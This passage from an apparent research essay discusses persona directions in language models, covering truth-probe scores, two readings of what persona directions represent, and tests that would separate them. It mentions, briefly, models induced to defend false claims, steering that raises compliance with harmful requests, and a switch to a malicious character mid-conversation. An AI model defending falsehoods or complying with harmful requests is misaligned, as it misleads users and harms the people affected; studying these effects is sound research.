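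Truth scores also don't closely match the model's behaviour. Open Character Training made the model defend false claims about as often as misalignment did, but raised truth scores less than half as much. Among statements for the same persona, the correlation between a statement's truth score and whether the model defended it averaged 0.21. Sturgeon and colleagues acknowledge that the probe may measure coherence or likelihood instead of belief. Ghosh found that removing truth directions left most of a persona's effect on answers in place, so a low truth score doesn't establish that the role-playing model disbelieves what it says.

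### Two readings of persona directions

On the stronger reading, a persona is a structured internal state that the model adopts and that shapes many kinds of behaviour. Anthropic's Persona Selection Model is a version of this view. As Sturgeon and colleagues describe it, a model constantly infers which persona best fits the context, because it learned in early training to take on the character of whoever wrote a text.

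*Where is the Mind?* considers what this could mean for the question of which part of an AI system, if any, is a mind. One candidate is the virtual instance, the model as it takes part in a single conversation. The paper argues that information carried forward from earlier tokens gives such an instance some psychological continuity. It also introduces two views in which personas help determine what counts as one mind, either within an instance or at the level of the model. If a model switches from a helpful assistant to a malicious character halfway through a conversation, there is still one virtual instance, but a persona-based view could count two minds.

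Such a view requires personas that are coherent enough to count. A philosopher who ties belief to internal representations would also want those representations to function as beliefs and desires, so separate clusters on a map of roles wouldn't be enough.

On the weaker reading, persona directions only summarise how a model's responses differ. This reading can accommodate a successful steering experiment, because adding whatever distinguishes consultants' replies from ghosts' should make the next reply more like a consultant's. The readings differ more clearly on these tests:

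| Test | Structured internal states predict | A summary of responses predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Cross roles with writing styles | Scores follow the role | Scores follow the style |
| Run a separate text-embedding model on the replies | It misses much of the structure | It finds nearly the same structure |
| Steer along a direction built from one kind of behaviour | Identity, values and other behaviour change together | Mostly behaviour of that kind changes |
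| Give the same neutral text to models trained to have different characters | Scores differ in line with each character | Scores differ only through general drift |

The Assistant Axis does fairly well on the steering test, since steering along it changes both a model's stated identity and its compliance with harmful requests. Fine-tuning experiments also support the stronger reading, because persona vectors respond to traits that appear without prompting, though Little John's misread dialogue supports the weaker reading.

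The belief results count against one version of the stronger reading, in which a model that takes on a character also adopts that character's whole view of the world. They are compatible with a weaker version, in which a persona controls the model's identity, tone and willingness to comply, but most of its factual knowledge doesn't change. A direction could track this kind of persona state and still pick up the style in which the model usually expresses it.
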